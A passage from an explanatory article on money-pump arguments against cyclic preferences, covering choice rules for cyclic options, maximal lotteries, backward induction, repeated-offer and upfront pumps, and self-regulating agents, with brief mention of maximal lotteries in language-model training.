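A trader might still make money from someone who acts on whichever description he is thinking about at the time. The trader could talk about the goddess and charge Agamemnon a fee to switch from refusing to sacrificing, then talk about the girl and charge him to switch back. But Agamemnon's preferences would then be changing between the trades, and the standard money pump requires them to stay fixed. Richard Pettigrew, whose view Dohrn discusses, interprets such behaviour as a change in preferences.

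### What a money pump must ignore

A money pump depends on the same goods coming up in several offers. The coffee drinker's preference for C over A, for example, has to hold when the trader offers C in exchange for A, not only when she chooses between the two cups at a counter. The cup she gets back at the end must also be just like the one she gave up, apart from the payment. So the description of an outcome has to include what she finally gets and what she has paid, but leave out how she came to hold the cup, what else she could have had, what she held in the meantime and how the trader described his offers. If she cared about any of the things left out, or about her earlier plans or having been pumped, she might refuse a trade, or the final cup might not be a worse version of the original. Gustafsson counts the possibility of the pump as one of the substantial assumptions of his argument,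 because some outcomes may be unable to occur in the order the pump requires.

How reasonable it is to leave these things out depends on the goods and on how the trader arranges the sale. Mr. S., who preferred each of three jobs to one of the others, might well care about the route if he had to spend a year in each job. He would have less reason to care if the department head exchanged three unsigned contracts in one afternoon. The same is true of apartments if the trader deals in leases that start next month. Vouchers and tickets suit the trader because the buyer doesn't use them until the trading is over.

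The assumption is least plausible for someone who feels regret, because what she passes up affects how she feels about what she gets. Winning $1 when she could have had $2 feels different from winning $1 when she could have had $3. If it is rational to care about that difference, then a gamble chosen over one rival is not the same outcome as that gamble chosen over another, and her preferences over outcomes may not form a cycle even if her preferences over the gambles do. The coffee drinker does not have this defense, because she would have to care whether she had held a cup with one lump of sugar before.

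## Choosing when every option is worse than another

A planner needs a goal, but Nostalgebraist conceded that a preference graph does not show where a planner with a cycle should stop. This problem arises even without trading. Suppose the café puts all three cups on the counter and lets the first coffee drinker (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A) take one. The usual advice, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, is to take an option to which she prefers no other. But she prefers C to A, A to B and B to C, so no cup satisfies the rule.

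She will presumably still take a cup. Whether she can do so rationally depends on how much her preferences between pairs of cups imply about a choice from all three.

### Vicious and benign cycles

Rabinowicz thinks cyclic preferences may imply very little about what to choose from all the options together. He treats a preference as a judgment about which options are worthy of choice. Let W(S) be the options the agent would judge worthy of choice if it had to choose from the set S. Then X ≻ Y means that W({X, Y}) contains only X. The coffee drinker's preferences settle W for each pair of cups but leave W({A, B, C}) open. The agent could judge a cup worthy of choice among the three even though it would reject that cup in one of the pairs.

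Rabinowicz calls a cycle "vicious" if W is undefined for the whole set, so that no choice from it would be rational, and "benign" if W picks out at least one option. The woman choosing among three homes probably has a benign cycle. Each home is best in one respect, second in another and worst in the third. She can reasonably judge all three equally worthy of choice, although she has a clear preference between any two.

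The coffee drinker can also extend her own rule, taste first and then sugar, to three cups. She might first reject any cup that tastes worse than another, and then take the remaining cup with the least sugar. She would reject A because C tastes better, and then take B. The result is a little odd, since A tastes the same to her as B and has less sugar. But the procedure gives an answer using only the concerns she started with.

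Sobel's two notions of preference suggest another way a cycle can be benign. As Rabinowicz presents them, an agent's "preference tout court" reflects how welcome each option would be, given the agent's current beliefs. As long as those beliefs stay fixed, these preferences form a ranking. The agent's "pairwise preference" between X and Y is the preference tout court it would have if it assumed it would get one of them. Each pair calls for a different assumption, which can change what the agent expects the options to be like, so pairwise preferences can form a cycle.

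Suppose, for example, that a restaurant always makes soup when it has fresh fish, and never otherwise. A diner likes fresh fish best, then soup, then steak, and yesterday's fish least. If she assumes the kitchen can offer only fish or soup, she infers that the fish is fresh and prefers it to the soup. She also prefers soup to steak. If she assumes the kitchen can offer only steak or fish, she infers that there is no soup and that the fish is yesterday's, so she prefers steak. Her pairwise preferences form a cycle (fish ≻ soup ≻ steak ≻ fish), but if the kitchen offers all three, she can order the fish. Rabinowicz points out that an agent can make the same kind of assumption about any set of options, so on this account every cycle is benign.

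This doesn't help the coffee drinker. She already knows how each cup tastes and how much sugar it contains, so she learns nothing about the cups by assuming that she will get one of two. Since her beliefs don't change, Sobel's account implies that she should have a ranking.

### Choosing by the arrows alone

Even if a cycle is benign, the agent needs a rule for choosing, and the rule should at least exclude obviously bad choices. Gustafsson compares rules on four options: the three cups and A−, which is cup A with a small charge. He assumes that A ≻ A− ≻ B and that C ≻ A−. In the table, one option "beats" another if the drinker prefers the first.

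| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C |
| A− | B | A, C |
| B | C | A, A− |
| C | A, A− | B |

The Maximization Rule again selects nothing, because every option is worse than another. A better rule should permit at least one option but exclude A−, since the drinker could have the same cup without the charge.

A rule that Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1970 permits the drinker to choose A−, and so to pay for a cup that she could have for free. The rule permits any option in a group that no outside option beats and that contains no smaller group of the same kind. If the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, this group is the "top cycle", which consists of every option that beats each of the others either directly or through a chain. A− is in the top cycle because it beats B directly, C through B, and A through B and C (A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A).

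The Uncovered-Choice Rule, which the naive agent used earlier, does better. It excludes A− because A beats A− and also beats B, the only option that A− beats. It permits A, B and C.

The two rules differ in the length of the chain they allow. Suppose that Y beats X. The uncovered rule keeps X only if X beats some option Z that Y does not beat. If there are no ties, Z must beat Y, so X ≻ Z ≻ Y. An option therefore survives if it beats every other option directly or through one intermediate. A− needs two intermediates, B and C, to reach A, so the uncovered rule eliminates it.

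The drinker still doesn't know which of A, B and C to take. No rule based only on the arrows, and not on the cups' names, can single out one of them. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the arrows among the three cups stay the same, so such a rule must permit all three or none.

She could also consider how strong her preferences are. Suppose she prefers A to B with strength 1, B to C with strength 2, and C to A with strength 3. Then she might take B, because the only cup she prefers to it is A, and that preference is the weakest of the three. This is a reasonable way to pick a cup, but she would still rather have A.

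### Lotteries that no option beats

If the drinker can leave the choice to chance, she does have an option to which she prefers no other. The idea comes from a theory that Peter Fishburn published in 1982, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Ordinary utility theory gives each option a number. Fishburn's theory gives a number φ(X, Y) to each pair, which is the strength of the agent's preference for X over Y. The strength is negative if the agent prefers Y, so φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y). For lotteries p and q, the theory averages these strengths over every combination of prizes:

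φ(p, q) = Σ p(x)·q(y)·φ(x, y).

The agent prefers p to q if and only if φ(p, q) > 0. Brandl and Brandt (2017) explain in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that the theory does not require transitivity or independence. If preferences satisfy both, φ(p, q) reduces to the difference between the expected utilities of p and q. For gambles that are independent of each other, the theory coincides with regret theory.

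The strengths can be tested. With the strengths above, the drinker should be indifferent between cup B and a lottery that gives her A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, because 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0.

Now let a be the strength of her preference for A over B, b for B over C, and c for C over A. A lottery that gives her the cups with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C compares with each cup as follows:

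- with A: c·p_C − a·p_B
- with B: a·p_A − b·p_C
- with C: b·p_B − c·p_A

All three amounts are zero if the probabilities are proportional to (b, c, a). Each cup's weight is therefore the strength of her preference between the other two. For a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, the lottery gives her A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. The table shows what each prize contributes to the comparison.

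| Lottery compared with | Drawing A | Drawing B | Drawing C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| B | +1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

No cup beats this lottery, and neither does any other lottery over the three cups, because the comparison would be an average of these zeros. If all her preferences were equally strong, each cup would have a probability of one third, as in the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors.

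The lottery also beats the soured option. Suppose the charge lowers the strength of her preference over B from 1 to 0.9, raises the strength of her preference for C from 3 to 3.1, and makes A− worse than A by 0.1. The comparison between the lottery and A− is then

1/3 × 0.1 − 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 3.1 = 0.1,

so she prefers the lottery.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces such "maximal lotteries" to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, who used them to choose among candidates when majority preferences form a cycle. With finitely many options, at least one maximal lottery always exists. This can be shown with a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player with the worse option pays the other an amount equal to the strength of the preference between them. Because the game is the same for both players, the minimax theorem of game theory implies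 that each has a way of randomizing that loses nothing on average against any opponent, and this is a maximal lottery. If one option beats all the others, like cup D in an earlier example, the lottery gives it a probability of 1.

Some recent work on training language models uses the same solution. Developers usually train models on scores, which cannot represent a majority cycle. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for the model that does best against whichever rival is hardest for it to beat, judged by how often people prefer its responses to the rival's. For a single prompt with finitely many possible responses, the solution is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, which changes the result.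 *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also applies these lotteries to language models.

### After the draw

Brandl and Brandt think mixtures help answer the money-pump argument. They object that the trader offers only separate sets of options and never lets the agent choose from all possible mixtures. If the agent could, it would pick its favourite mixture and "would not be tempted to exchange it" later.

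This is true of the lottery ticket only in a weak sense. The drinker is indifferent between the ticket and each cup, so a trader could get her to swap the ticket for cup A by adding a cent. After the draw, she no longer has the ticket but a particular cup, and she would prefer one of the others. She has no reason to draw again, because she is indifferent between the cup she holds and a new ticket.

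The lottery may even leave her more tempted than an ordinary choice would. Suppose the strengths are the dollars that she would pay for a swap. She would pay up to $3 to exchange A for C, $1 to exchange B for A, and $2 to exchange C for B. With the lottery's probabilities, the average is

1/3 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/6 × 2,

or about $1.83. If she simply took B, she would be willing to pay only $1. So if she expects someone to offer her swaps afterwards, the lottery looks like a worse choice than B.

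Some mixtures can be carried out by averaging the options instead of drawing one at random. In Brandl and Brandt's main example, 100 delegates must choose among four proposals, A to D, for dividing a national budget between education, transportation, health and the military. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. By the rule above, A, B and C should have weights proportional to (10, 10, 40), which gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. D gets no weight. Averaging the proposals with these weights gives 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transportation, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. The delegates never end up with B alone, so they are never tempted to exchange it for A.

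This solution assumes that the delegates judge an average of two budgets in the same way as a lottery between them. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that this rules out diminishing returns and departments whose spending is more useful in combination. Mixing works less well for the coffee drinker. If she blended her cups in the lottery's proportions, she would get a cup with between one and two lumps of sugar. She presumably couldn't tell it from a cup with one lump, so she would prefer A because it has less sugar.

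### A single choice from all three

Gustafsson (2013) argued that the real fault in cyclic preferences does not depend on a series of trades. Levy sets out the argument in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014). It builds on Davidson and colleagues' main objection to Mr. S., that whichever job he picked, he would prefer another. The department head could offer him all three contracts at once and make him take one. If it is irrational to choose one option while preferring another that is available, Mr. S. cannot choose rationally.

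On this view, the money pump is just a dramatic illustration of preferences that cannot produce a stable choice. Whether Mr. S. might foresee the trades, or resolve to refuse some of them, would then be irrelevant, because the argument doesn't involve any trades. In his later book, Gustafsson refers to a similar argument, based on regret, that Gordon Tullock made in 1964.

The argument assumes the Maximization Rule, which even an agent with a good ranking cannot follow on an endless menu of dollar amounts. But Mr. S. has only three contracts to choose from, and it is more reasonable to expect that an agent with rational preferences can follow the rule on a finite menu. Gustafsson could therefore limit the rule to finite menus.

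Piper (2014) objects in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that a single choice cannot involve a cycle. If Mr. S. chooses only once, the contract he takes is by definition the one he most prefers, and only other choices could show that he prefers something else. This objection assumes that people have no preferences until their choices reveal them. But if preferring X to Y means that one would choose X over Y, Mr. S. can have all three preferences before he makes any choice.

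Levy has a better objection. If the department head makes Mr. S. choose, Mr. S. will take some contract, but it doesn't follow that he will prefer another one in that situation. Gustafsson infers this from preferences between pairs, and so assumes that those preferences still hold when all three contracts are available. Levy thinks the argument needs at least Sen's principle, the rule from the cake example that an option chosen from a larger menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. By this principle, if Mr. S. took A from all three, he should also take A when the only alternative is C, but he would take C. The same reasoning rules out taking B or C from all three.

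Levy illustrates preferences that do not carry over with Broome's man, who is choosing between home, Rome and mountaineering. If all three are available, he can happily go to Rome, because that choice seems cultured rather than cowardly. Since he has no cycle once the outcomes include cowardice, Levy also considers an agent for whom choosing C over A is equivalent to choosing C over B. He argues that even this agent may see choosing C over both A and B as different. She could then take A from the three without preferring C to it in that situation. Levy claims only that this argument fails to show what is wrong with her preferences, not that they are rational.

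It is hard to see how the coffee drinker could use this reply. If she doesn't care whether she passed up A or B to get C, it is unclear why she should care that she passed up both. Having B on the counter doesn't change the taste of the other cups or how much sugar is in them. Suppose she takes A, and the waiter then says that B has run out. Her choice is now between A and C, so she puts A back and takes C, even though she had already turned B down.

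Any method of picking one cup from the three leads to such reversals if she also follows her preferences between pairs. Whichever cup she picks, the waiter can remove the cup it beats, leaving her to choose between her cup and the one that beats it. Lotteries avoid this problem as long as she can choose any mixture of the available cups. Brandl and Brandt show that choices among mixtures can satisfy a version of Sen's principle even if preferences among the options themselves are cyclic. In their budget example, the delegates would choose the same mixture if someone withdrew proposal D.

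But when an agent must choose a single option outright, Gustafsson's argument needs Sen's principle as a premise. Anyone who thinks such an agent can have a benign cycle has already rejected that principle.

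## Whether foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences

The first coffee drinker (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A) has no best choice when the café puts all three cups on the counter, but a trader offers her only one swap at a time. If she can predict how she will answer his later offers, each swap is a choice between two final outcomes, and her preferences settle every such choice. Rabinowicz points out that it therefore makes no difference to a money pump whether her cycle is vicious or benign. Her knowledge of the trader's plan, however, may matter a great deal.

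### Schick's reply

The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that a person who sees what the trader is planning "may well reject the offer and thus stop the pump". An imagined pizza eater with cyclic tastes in toppings gives the same reply in the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, and nostalgebraist's claim about planning is another version of it.

Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, gives the simplest form of the reply. The drinker should refuse the first offer because she would then keep cup A and all her money, whereas if she accepts, she will eventually hold cup A again and have less money. This argument is slightly too simple, because someone with the sense to refuse the first offer for that reason should also have the sense to stop partway through the cycle.

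An agent who uses backward induction takes this into account. Suppose the trader offers her C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and leaves for good as soon as she refuses. A− is cup A with a small charge. She works out her last choice first.

| Offer | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses, she ends with | She would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A− for B | A− | B | accept |
| Second: B for C | A− | C | refuse |
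| First: C for A | C | A | accept |

She makes one swap, keeps C and pays nothing. The second row assumes, as before, that she prefers C to A−. If she didn't, she would still be safe, because she would foresee that the first swap leads to A− and refuse it.

A planner with cyclic preferences can also use backward induction to decide where to stop, though the stopping point is rather arbitrary because it depends on the number of offers. Suppose the trader charges a dollar per swap and announces the maximum number of offers he will make, which may be enough to go round the loop several times, but stops if she refuses one. She would accept the last offer. She would refuse the offer before it, because accepting would lead her to accept the last one too, and two steps round the loop would leave her with a cup she likes less than the one she has. Knowing this, she would accept the offer before that,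 because it would move her only one step. Her answers alternate in this way back to the first offer. If the maximum is odd, she makes one swap and stops, and if it is even, she refuses at once.

If a refusal ends the trading, she never ends up with something she likes less than her original cup, however many offers there are. She correctly predicts where the first swap would lead, and makes it only if she prefers that outcome to what she has. Rabinowicz adds that she will always stop before completing a lap. If she stopped after a full lap, she would end up with a cup she had already held when she had paid less, so she would have stopped then instead.

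### A trader who keeps asking

In 1997 Rabinowicz found that a persistent trader can pump an agent who reasons backwards. The philosopher Edward McClennen had wrongly concluded in 1990 that no trader could do this, and Rabinowicz had made the same mistake in 1995.

Suppose the trader announces that he will make exactly three offers. Each time, he offers to swap the drinker's cup for the next one in her cycle for a dollar. If she refuses, he repeats the offer at the next stage. She starts with A₁₀ (cup A and $10). One swap leaves her with C₉, two with B₈ and three with A₇, regardless of when she swaps.

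She will accept the last offer, because the trader is offering a cup she prefers and no offers follow. If, at any earlier offer, she has made k swaps and expects to accept all m later offers whatever she does now, she will finish with k + m + 1 swaps by accepting and k + m by refusing. The first outcome is one step further around the loop and costs a dollar more, and she always prefers the outcome one step further on, so she accepts. The same argument then applies to the offer before, and so on back to the first.

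With N offers, she therefore makes N swaps and pays $N. Refusing any one offer means exactly one fewer swap, so at each offer she compares N swaps at $N with N − 1 swaps at $N − 1. When N is 3, she compares A₇ with B₈ at every offer and chooses A₇. She would much rather have A₁₀, but that requires three refusals, and she cannot rely on herself to refuse any of the offers. With 300 offers, she would go through the cycle a hundred times and lose $300, provided she had the money and still thought each swap worth a dollar.

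In the standard pump, she can keep the cup she holds by refusing an offer, but here refusing only postpones the swap. Refusing never looks better to her, even though she can see the entire scheme from the start.

One of nostalgebraist's commenters reaches a different conclusion about a similar case. A waiter lets a customer with cyclic tastes change her pizza for a dollar, and repeats the offer a known number of times. The commenter says that with two offers, she will refuse the first because she knows that changing now would lead her to change again. With more offers, the commenter says, she will keep refusing until the last one and then change.

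Waiting leaves the drinker with C₉, and accepting both offers leaves her with B₈. She prefers B to C by more than a dollar, or she would not be willing to pay for that change, so she should accept both. Refusing the first offer does not let her keep A₁₀, because she is going to accept the last one anyway. If it did, the commenter's advice would make sense, since she prefers A₁₀ to B₈.

The case is different if the waiter lets her change to any flavour she likes. With two offers, she will move one step around the cycle at the last offer whatever she does at the first. Keeping A for now therefore leads to C₉, changing to C leads to B₈, and changing to B leads to A₈. She prefers B₈ to C₉, A₈ to B₈ and C₉ to A₈, so she faces the same problem as at the counter with three cups. Waiting may then be permissible, along with the other two choices. Backward induction gives a definite answer only when,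 at each choice, she has just two outcomes to compare or one outcome beats all the others.

### Trust after a mistake

To decide whether to accept the first of the repeated offers, the drinker has to predict what she would do if she refused it. But she concludes that refusing would be a mistake, so she is assuming that making this mistake would give her no reason to doubt that she will choose rationally afterwards. Game theorists and philosophers including Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden raised this objection to backward induction in the late 1980s. It applies to any series of choices where backward induction involves reasoning about situations that a rational agent would never reach.

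Gustafsson shows how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose only the last step of the loop costs anything, so that three swaps leave the drinker with A−. She expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would refuse the other two and keep C, whereas if she refused it, she would accept the other two and end with B. Since she prefers B to C, she should refuse the first offer. Her prediction about what would follow acceptance is strange, because she would be turning down cups that she prefers. But accepting is now a mistake by her own reckoning, so the strange behaviour occurs only after a mistake. Her expectations are consistent, and she never pays. (She doesn't do very well, either. She started with A and ends with B, which she likes less.)

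Dougherty thinks that Rabinowicz made an error here. Rabinowicz wrote that the last choice in his short pump is the only one the agent can reach by making a mistake, and that this choice involves no predictions. Dougherty is right that this does not hold for repeated offers, since refusing the first offer leads to a second offer with a third still to come. But Rabinowicz made the remark about the standard pump, before he introduced repeated offers. It is correct there, because the drinker reaches the second offer by a rational swap.

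Rabinowicz also suggested that an agent who firmly believed at the start that she was rational could dismiss a lapse or two as isolated mistakes. Dougherty replies that this does not cover an agent whose belief was weak to begin with. He adds that even a fairly confident agent who imagines having refused twice in a row might think a tendency to choose badly more likely than a coincidence. Rabinowicz's suggestion seems good enough for most people when there are three offers, but it works less well as the series gets longer. To collect $300, a trader needs a drinker who believes she would choose rationally even after 299 lapses.

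### Paying to be left alone

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem with the Upfront Money Pump, which reverses the order of the offers and lets each acceptance end the trading. The drinker has cup A. The trader first asks her to pay him a small sum to keep it, after which he will leave. If she refuses, he offers B for A. If she refuses again, he offers C for A.

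| Offer | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses, she ends with | She would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C | accept |
| First: A− for A | A− | B | accept |

So she pays to keep a cup she could have kept by saying no three times. In effect, she pays the trader to withhold an offer that she would rather not receive but knows she would accept. Unlike the reasoning about the standard pump, the table does not rely on a comparison between A− and C.

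Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so the pump needs only a modest assumption. As long as the drinker has made no mistake, she must choose rationally and trust herself to do so at any later choice she can reach without a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue by contradiction.

1. Suppose that she could refuse both the first and the second offer without a mistake. She would then choose rationally at the third and take C. But at the second offer she would foresee this, and she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would have been a mistake after all.
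2. Suppose that she could refuse the first offer without a mistake. She would then choose rationally at the second and, by step 1, take B. But at the first offer she would foresee this, and she prefers A− to B. So refusing the first offer is a mistake too.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that she still has a rational option, which is to accept the first offer. They say she can consistently expect to end with B if she refuses, and that accepting is clearly rational given that expectation.

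The same argument does not work for repeated offers. One can show that if refusing the first offer were rational, she would end up with B. To conclude that refusing is a mistake, one would also have to show that accepting leads to A−. But accepting is followed by two more choices, and if accepting were a mistake, she might do anything at those choices. In the upfront pump, she gets A− as soon as she accepts, so one does not have to predict any later choices.

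The pump also works on longer loops. If X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁ and the agent holds X₁, the trader first offers to let her keep X₁ for a small charge, then offers X₂, X₃ and so on up to Xₙ. She would accept Xₙ at the last offer, so she would accept Xₙ₋₁ at the offer before it, and so on back to the first offer, where she pays to keep X₁.

Rabinowicz had come close to this pump in 2001. In his earlier case, the trader offers the drinker B for A, then C for B, then A⁺ for C, where A⁺ is cup A with some extra money, though not enough to make her prefer it to C. A refusal ends the trading. She could reach A⁺ by accepting every swap, but she would refuse the last one, and therefore the second, and therefore the first. She keeps A and misses an improvement, as the greedy agent did when it would not take a detour, but she misses it because she plans. Rabinowicz believed at the time that no trader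 could take money from a cyclic agent without relying on trust after mistakes. The upfront pump, which turns the forgone bonus into a charge, is a counterexample.

The charge can also be large. Suppose that, however much the drinker already has to pay, she would pay one cent more to get whichever of two neighbouring cups in her loop she prefers. The trader first offers to let her keep A for $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, he offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. There are more than a hundred million offers, and she slightly prefers each one to the next. So she accepts the first and pays over a million dollars to keep the cup she already has.

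Backward induction is harmless in an agent whose preferences form a ranking, so it cannot produce a result like that on its own. Such an agent first works out which of two outcomes she would take at her last choice. One choice earlier, she would take the better of that outcome and another. When she has worked back to the start, transitivity guarantees that she has picked the best outcome she could reach. In a finite series of offers, she therefore never pays for what she could have kept for free. Nostalgebraist's claim that planning prevents money pumps is always true for this agent, but for the coffee drinker it depends on the order in which the trader makes his offers and on what happens when she refuses one.

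Another fair objection is that the free cup A may never have been available to her. At the first offer she can't make her later self refuse B, so she pays for the best outcome she can secure. Gustafsson agrees that her choice seems rational given her preferences, but he is criticizing the preferences themselves, and he argues that their cycle prevents her from securing A. This seems right as an explanation, since with the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C she would refuse all three offers without needing self-control. Like the standard pump, the argument assumes that she ignores options she can no longer reach.

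Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, restated the argument using only one-syllable words. He complained that it had not caught on, citing work by Sergio Tenenbaum from 2020 and Johann Frick from 2022. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also use the weaker assumption about trust in a money pump against ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known chances over bets with unknown ones.

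### Three pints of ice cream

Dougherty tries to do without predictions. In his example, a customer named Jones owns a pint each of vanilla (A), chocolate (B) and strawberry (C) ice cream, and has the usual cyclic preferences among them. The trader announces three deals and will offer each one regardless of what she does about the others. In deal 1 she gives up a pint of A and a little money for a pint of C. In deal 2 she swaps a pint of C for one of B, and in deal 3 a pint of B for one of A. She can accept or refuse each deal, so she can respond in eight ways.

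| | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 | Pints of A | Pints of B | Pints of C | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | refuse | accept | accept | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3 | accept | accept | refuse | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | refuse | accept | refuse | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 5 | accept | refuse | accept | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 6 | refuse | refuse | accept | 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
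| 7 | accept | refuse | refuse | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 8 | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Rows 1 and 2 differ only in her answer to deal 1. In row 1 she has an extra pint of C, and in row 2 she has an extra pint of A and a little more money. She prefers row 1. The same holds for rows 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, so she prefers to accept deal 1 whatever she expects to do about the other deals. Comparing rows 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8 shows that she also prefers to accept deal 2, and a third set of pairs gives the same result for deal 3. But if she accepts all three, she ends in row 1 with the ice cream she started with and less money, and she prefers row 8 to that.

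This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma that Jones plays against herself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed. Similarly, accepting is better for Jones whatever she chooses later, so she has reason to accept even if she doesn't believe her later choices will be rational.

One of the argument's two other assumptions is that her preference between two flavours does not depend on what else is in her freezer. Dougherty imagines another customer, Smith, who has the same cycle when choosing single pints but a consistent ranking once he owns at least two. The pump does not work on Smith, though his preferences seem irrational too. It also would not work on Mr. S., because he cannot hold several of his three professorships at once and trade one of them.

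The other assumption is that her choices do not influence each other. Suppose accepting deal 1 would cause her to accept the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them. Then she is choosing between row 1 and row 8, and she should refuse. Dougherty thinks it is enough if her choices leave her preferences unchanged and she always chooses on the basis of her preferences alone, even if she reasons badly. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree. They argue that a bad choice now might make her less rational later, and an irrational agent could turn a deal down because she prefers to accept it.

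Dougherty saw no way to extend his argument to goods that people hold one at a time, but repeated offers may make this possible. If the drinker, who never holds more than one cup, treats her answers to the later offers as fixed, accepting now leaves her one step further round the loop than refusing would. She gets C instead of A if she will refuse both later offers, B instead of C if she will accept one, and A− instead of B if she will accept both. She prefers the first option in each pair, so accepting is again the better choice whatever she does later.

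Repeated offers make the assumption of independence less plausible. Jones faces the same deals 2 and 3 whatever she does about deal 1. With repeated offers, the drinker's next offer is B for C if she accepts now and C for A if she refuses. She might well be more likely to accept one of these than the other, and Gustafsson's example of predicted mistakes describes such a drinker.

### Refusing to end up with A−

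The upfront pump leads the drinker to A−, although she would never pick A− from a menu that also included A, B and C. This suggests another defence, which Gustafsson calls self-regulation. A self-regulating agent asks which outcomes she would pick if she could choose directly among all the outcomes of her available plans. She then avoids, if she can, any choice that might rationally lead her to an outcome she would not pick. In the upfront pump, the drinker would refuse to pay for A and probably take B at the next offer. She ends with a cup she likes less than A, but she hasn't paid for anything she could have kept for free.

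Gustafsson's main answer is that the proof by contradiction applies to her as well. If refusing the first offer were rational, she would then rationally take B, but she prefers A− to B. A committed self-regulator can reply that she rejects the proof's assumption that she should decide by comparing the two outcomes she expects. The reply is consistent, but she then has to choose the path to B over the path to A−, knowing where each leads and preferring A−, so her pairwise preferences no longer guide her choices. An agent who accepts this can avoid exploitation in many ways. *On Money Pumps* shows that behaviour can be invulnerable to pumps even if it satisfies none of the standard assumptions about consistent choice.

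Another answer is to design a pump in which self-regulation gives no guidance. In one such pump, by John Cantwell, which Gustafsson calls the Three-Way Money Pump, the drinker picks one of three pairs of cups, then a cup from that pair. The minus signs again stand for small charges.

| Pair | Her choice within the pair | Where she could have had that cup for free |
|---|---|---|
| A− or B | A− | third pair |
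| B− or C | B− | first pair |
| C− or A | C− | second pair |

Whichever pair she picks, she pays for a cup that was free in another pair. Self-regulation cannot help, because every sequence of choices leads to an outcome she would not pick from the full menu.

But it is doubtful that anyone is exploiting her. If she came in with A, she may leave with C−, which she prefers to A, and the trader has given up a cup of C to collect his small charge. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, citing Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016), conclude that the set-up is unsuitable as an exploitation scheme. Gustafsson also argues that ending up with A− when other choices would have led to A is not by itself a sign of irrationality. If it were, agents who are clearly rational would also count as irrational in some infinite series of offers.

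He therefore designed a pump in which the drinker owns a lottery ticket that gives her cup A, B or C with equal probability. Before the draw, the trader offers to let her keep the ticket and leave her alone if she pays him one cent. If she refuses, he offers after the draw to swap her cup for the next one in her cycle for two cents. Whichever cup she draws, she prefers the next one enough to accept.

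| She draws | Keeping the free ticket | Paying a cent before the draw | Refusing, then swapping for two cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A, less 1¢ | C, less 2¢ |
| B | B | B, less 1¢ | A, less 2¢ |
| C | C | C, less 1¢ | B, less 2¢ |

She foresees that if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with an equal chance of each cup and two cents less. If she accepts, she will have the same chances and one cent less. Gustafsson assumes that when two gambles offer the same chances of the same cups, she should prefer the one with the smaller charge. So she pays a cent for a ticket she could have kept for free. Self-regulation doesn't forbid this, because the free ticket is better than both outcomes she can expect, which leaves her no acceptable alternative to aim for.

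An agent doesn't need to plan ahead to fall for this pump. A greedy drinker would refuse to pay before the draw because she prefers the free ticket, but afterwards she would pay two cents for a swap and end up with the same chances as before. A naive drinker might plan to keep whatever cup she draws, but once she held it, she would compare it only with the next one and also pay two cents.

### A trader who does not know whom he is facing

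The upfront pump, by contrast, fails against a greedy drinker. She refuses to pay for A, refuses to swap A for B, and then gets C for nothing. With the standard pump, the greedy drinker pays and the planner gets C for nothing. A trader who has only these two pumps has to find out whether his customer is greedy or plans ahead, and if he guesses wrong, he gives away a cup.

Gustafsson's *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated* (*Mind*, April 2025) presents a single pump for all three kinds of agent in its title. A minimally sophisticated agent reasons backwards but trusts herself only at choices she can reach without making a mistake. Gustafsson also devised a drawing for the article of an impossible staircase on which A looks higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A (reproduced in Futility Closet's *Express*, 2025).

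The table shows how the older pumps work against each kind of agent. "Safe" means only that the agent does not pay for what she could have kept for free. She may still end up with a cup she likes less than her first. "Full trust" describes a planner who expects to choose rationally even after a mistake, and "limited trust" describes the minimally sophisticated planner. The entries for the naive agent assume she picks her plans by the Uncovered-Choice Rule.

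| Pump | Greedy | Naive | Planner, full trust | Planner, limited trust | Self-regulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pays | may pay | safe | safe | safe |
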